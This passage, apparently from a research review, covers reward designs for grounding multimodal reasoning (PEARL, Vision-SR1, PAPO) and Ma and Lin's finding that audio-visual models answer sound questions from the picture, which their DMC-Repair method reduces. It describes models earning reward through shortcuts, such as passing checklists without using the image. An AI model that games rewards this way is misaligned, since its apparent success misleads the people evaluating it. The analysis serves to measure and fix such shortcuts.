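Vision-SR1 did better than GRPO with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. Its released models were trained on its developers' own collection of questions, so differences in data may have affected this comparison if it used those models.

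Zhang and colleagues also added PEARL's parts in stages. The checklist raised GRPO's 7B average from 44.2 to 45.8. Changing how training selected prompts and removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model raised it to 46.7. Adding the gate and the weighting raised it to 47.9. So only part of PEARL's 3.7-point advantage over GRPO comes from linking reasoning to perception.

Some of PEARL's improvement seems to come from practising perception. Training the 7B model only on checklists for Geometry3K raised its average from 40.1 to 42.4. Training only on the main problems raised it to 43.0, and PEARL raised it to 45.4. On the main training data, longer checklists that covered more of the image gave an average of 45.5, compared with 47.9 for checklists based on the problem.

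A model could pass the checklist without using the image if the questions are easy to guess. GPT-4.1's instructions allow it to ask about facts stated in the original question. The model might also infer some answers from other items in the same checklist. Developers could run the checklist without images and remove the questions the model still answers correctly. GPT-4.1 can also misread the image, and training then rewards the model for agreeing with the mistake.

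Vision-SR1 measures whether a description is sufficient, PAPO measures sensitivity to masking, and PEARL measures answers to separate questions. None of these three rewards directly measures whether a model's reasoning used the right visual fact. Repeating each method's training with gray canvases would help show how much of its benchmark gain came from the images.

### Sounds answered from the picture

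Ma and Lin (2026) tested changes to both the reward and the data on models that take in sound and images in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*. They studied questions about only the sound or only the images, such as "Is there a cello sound?" In an ordinary video, the instrument on screen is usually the one playing, so a model can answer from the picture and earn full reward.

To find out which input the model used, the researchers took two clips with the same question but different answers, and combined each image with each sound. In the invented example in the next table, each entry is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive number means the model gives "yes" the higher probability.

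| Image | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 3 | −1 |
| Trumpet | 1 | −3 |

Changing the sound moves the number by 4 in each row, while changing the image moves it by 2 in each column. The Shortcut Index for questions about sound is the image's share of the total:

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|sound effect| + |image effect|)

Here it is 2/6, or 0.33. It would be zero if the model used only the sound and 0.5 if both had equal influence.

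The index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, and 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, which was built from Qwen2.5-Omni with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The image therefore influenced answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. On questions about the image, the image had more than twice the effect of the sound, so the models distinguished somewhat between the two kinds of question.

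### Modality rewards that failed

Ma and Lin first tried to reduce the shortcut with rewards for using the right input. In four designs, a judge assessed the model's description of the picture and sound. One judge graded the description on an open scale, and another gave a yes/no verdict on whether it was accurate and sufficient. In the other two, a judge answered the question from the description alone, much as in Vision-SR1.

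None of these rewards removed the shortcut after 1,000 training steps. The yes/no design was tested on too few questions to be conclusive. The other three increased the image's effect on questions about sound, but two of them also increased the sound's effect. The index changed by −0.002 to +0.019, a tiny amount compared with its starting value of about one half.

The rewards did not measure whether a description came from the sound or the picture. If a video shows someone playing a cello, the model can write "a cello is playing" without using the sound. The description is true and gives the judge enough information to answer the question correctly. The judge with the open scale made this problem worse by crediting visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound.

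Ma and Lin also considered rewarding a response if its preferred answer changed when they replaced the sound and stayed the same when they replaced the image. They abandoned this before training because none of the responses they tested, four for each of 179 prompts, met both conditions. Once the model had written its description and reasoning, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the image or sound. For such a reward to work, the model would have to write a new response after each replacement.

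### The repair that worked

The successful method trains on the mixed clips. The correct label for a question about sound always matches the audio, so a clip that shows a cello but plays a trumpet gets "no" for "Is there a cello sound?" The same clip gets "yes" if the question is whether a cello appears in the video. The model therefore has to use the question to decide whether to rely on the audio or the video.

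The method, DMC-Repair, used 6,176 combinations of images and sounds from a music dataset. It trained the model to answer directly, without writing any reasoning first. If s₊ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer and s₋ that of the other answer, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋))

When the correct answer leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. Once it leads by at least 1, the example no longer changes the model.

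On questions held back from development, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, a reduction of 59.9%. When picture and sound conflicted, the model's written answers also followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The written answers are a more independent test, because the index measures almost the same quantity as the training loss. On the development questions, the model followed the sound on about 61% of conflicting clips, up from 43%, so the shortcut was weaker but still common.

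Both the conflicting clips and their labels mattered. Removing one input during training, instead of creating a conflict, left the index about twice as high as the full method did. Labelling the conflicting clips as mismatches had a similar result. With those labels, the model could learn to detect a conflict without learning which input the question referred to.

The improvement carried over to another dataset, with questions about everyday sounds, where the image's effect fell by 62% and answers followed the sound 18 points more often. DMC-Repair also halved the index for MiniCPM-o-2.6. Accuracy on unaltered clips did not fall, and accuracy on direct answers to questions about sound rose from 64.2% to 72.3%.

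Ma and Lin then trained the repaired model for another 8,274 steps of GRPO on ordinary data. The index on the held-back questions did not change, and the share of answers that followed the sound rose another nine points. On the development questions, the average size of the image's effect rose from 0.34 to 0.51, still far below the original 1.28.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may preserve the repair for the same reason it did not remove the original shortcut. When picture and sound support the same answer, the model gets the same reward whichever one it relies on, so training puts little pressure on it to switch.

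It is less clear why adding mixed clips to reinforcement learning, without the repair, lowered the index by only 0.021. Ye and colleagues got a large improvement from GRPO by changing only the questions. Their constructed plots offered almost no reward for guessing, whereas Ma and Lin combined the mixed clips with ordinary data in which the picture still worked as a shortcut. DMC-Repair also gave the model the correct answer to every mixed clip, while GRPO could only reinforce answers that the model happened to produce. Training one copy of the model with GRPO and another with Ma and Lin's loss, on the same mixed clips for the same time, would help separate these explanations.

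DMC-Repair also needs pairs of clips with the same question and different answers, and a label for whether each question concerns the picture, the sound or both. Some questions, such as whether the cello on screen is always playing, cannot use mixed clips because combining one clip's picture with another's sound may leave no known correct answer. Ma and Lin kept only the original clips for these questions, and accuracy on them rose by 3.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.
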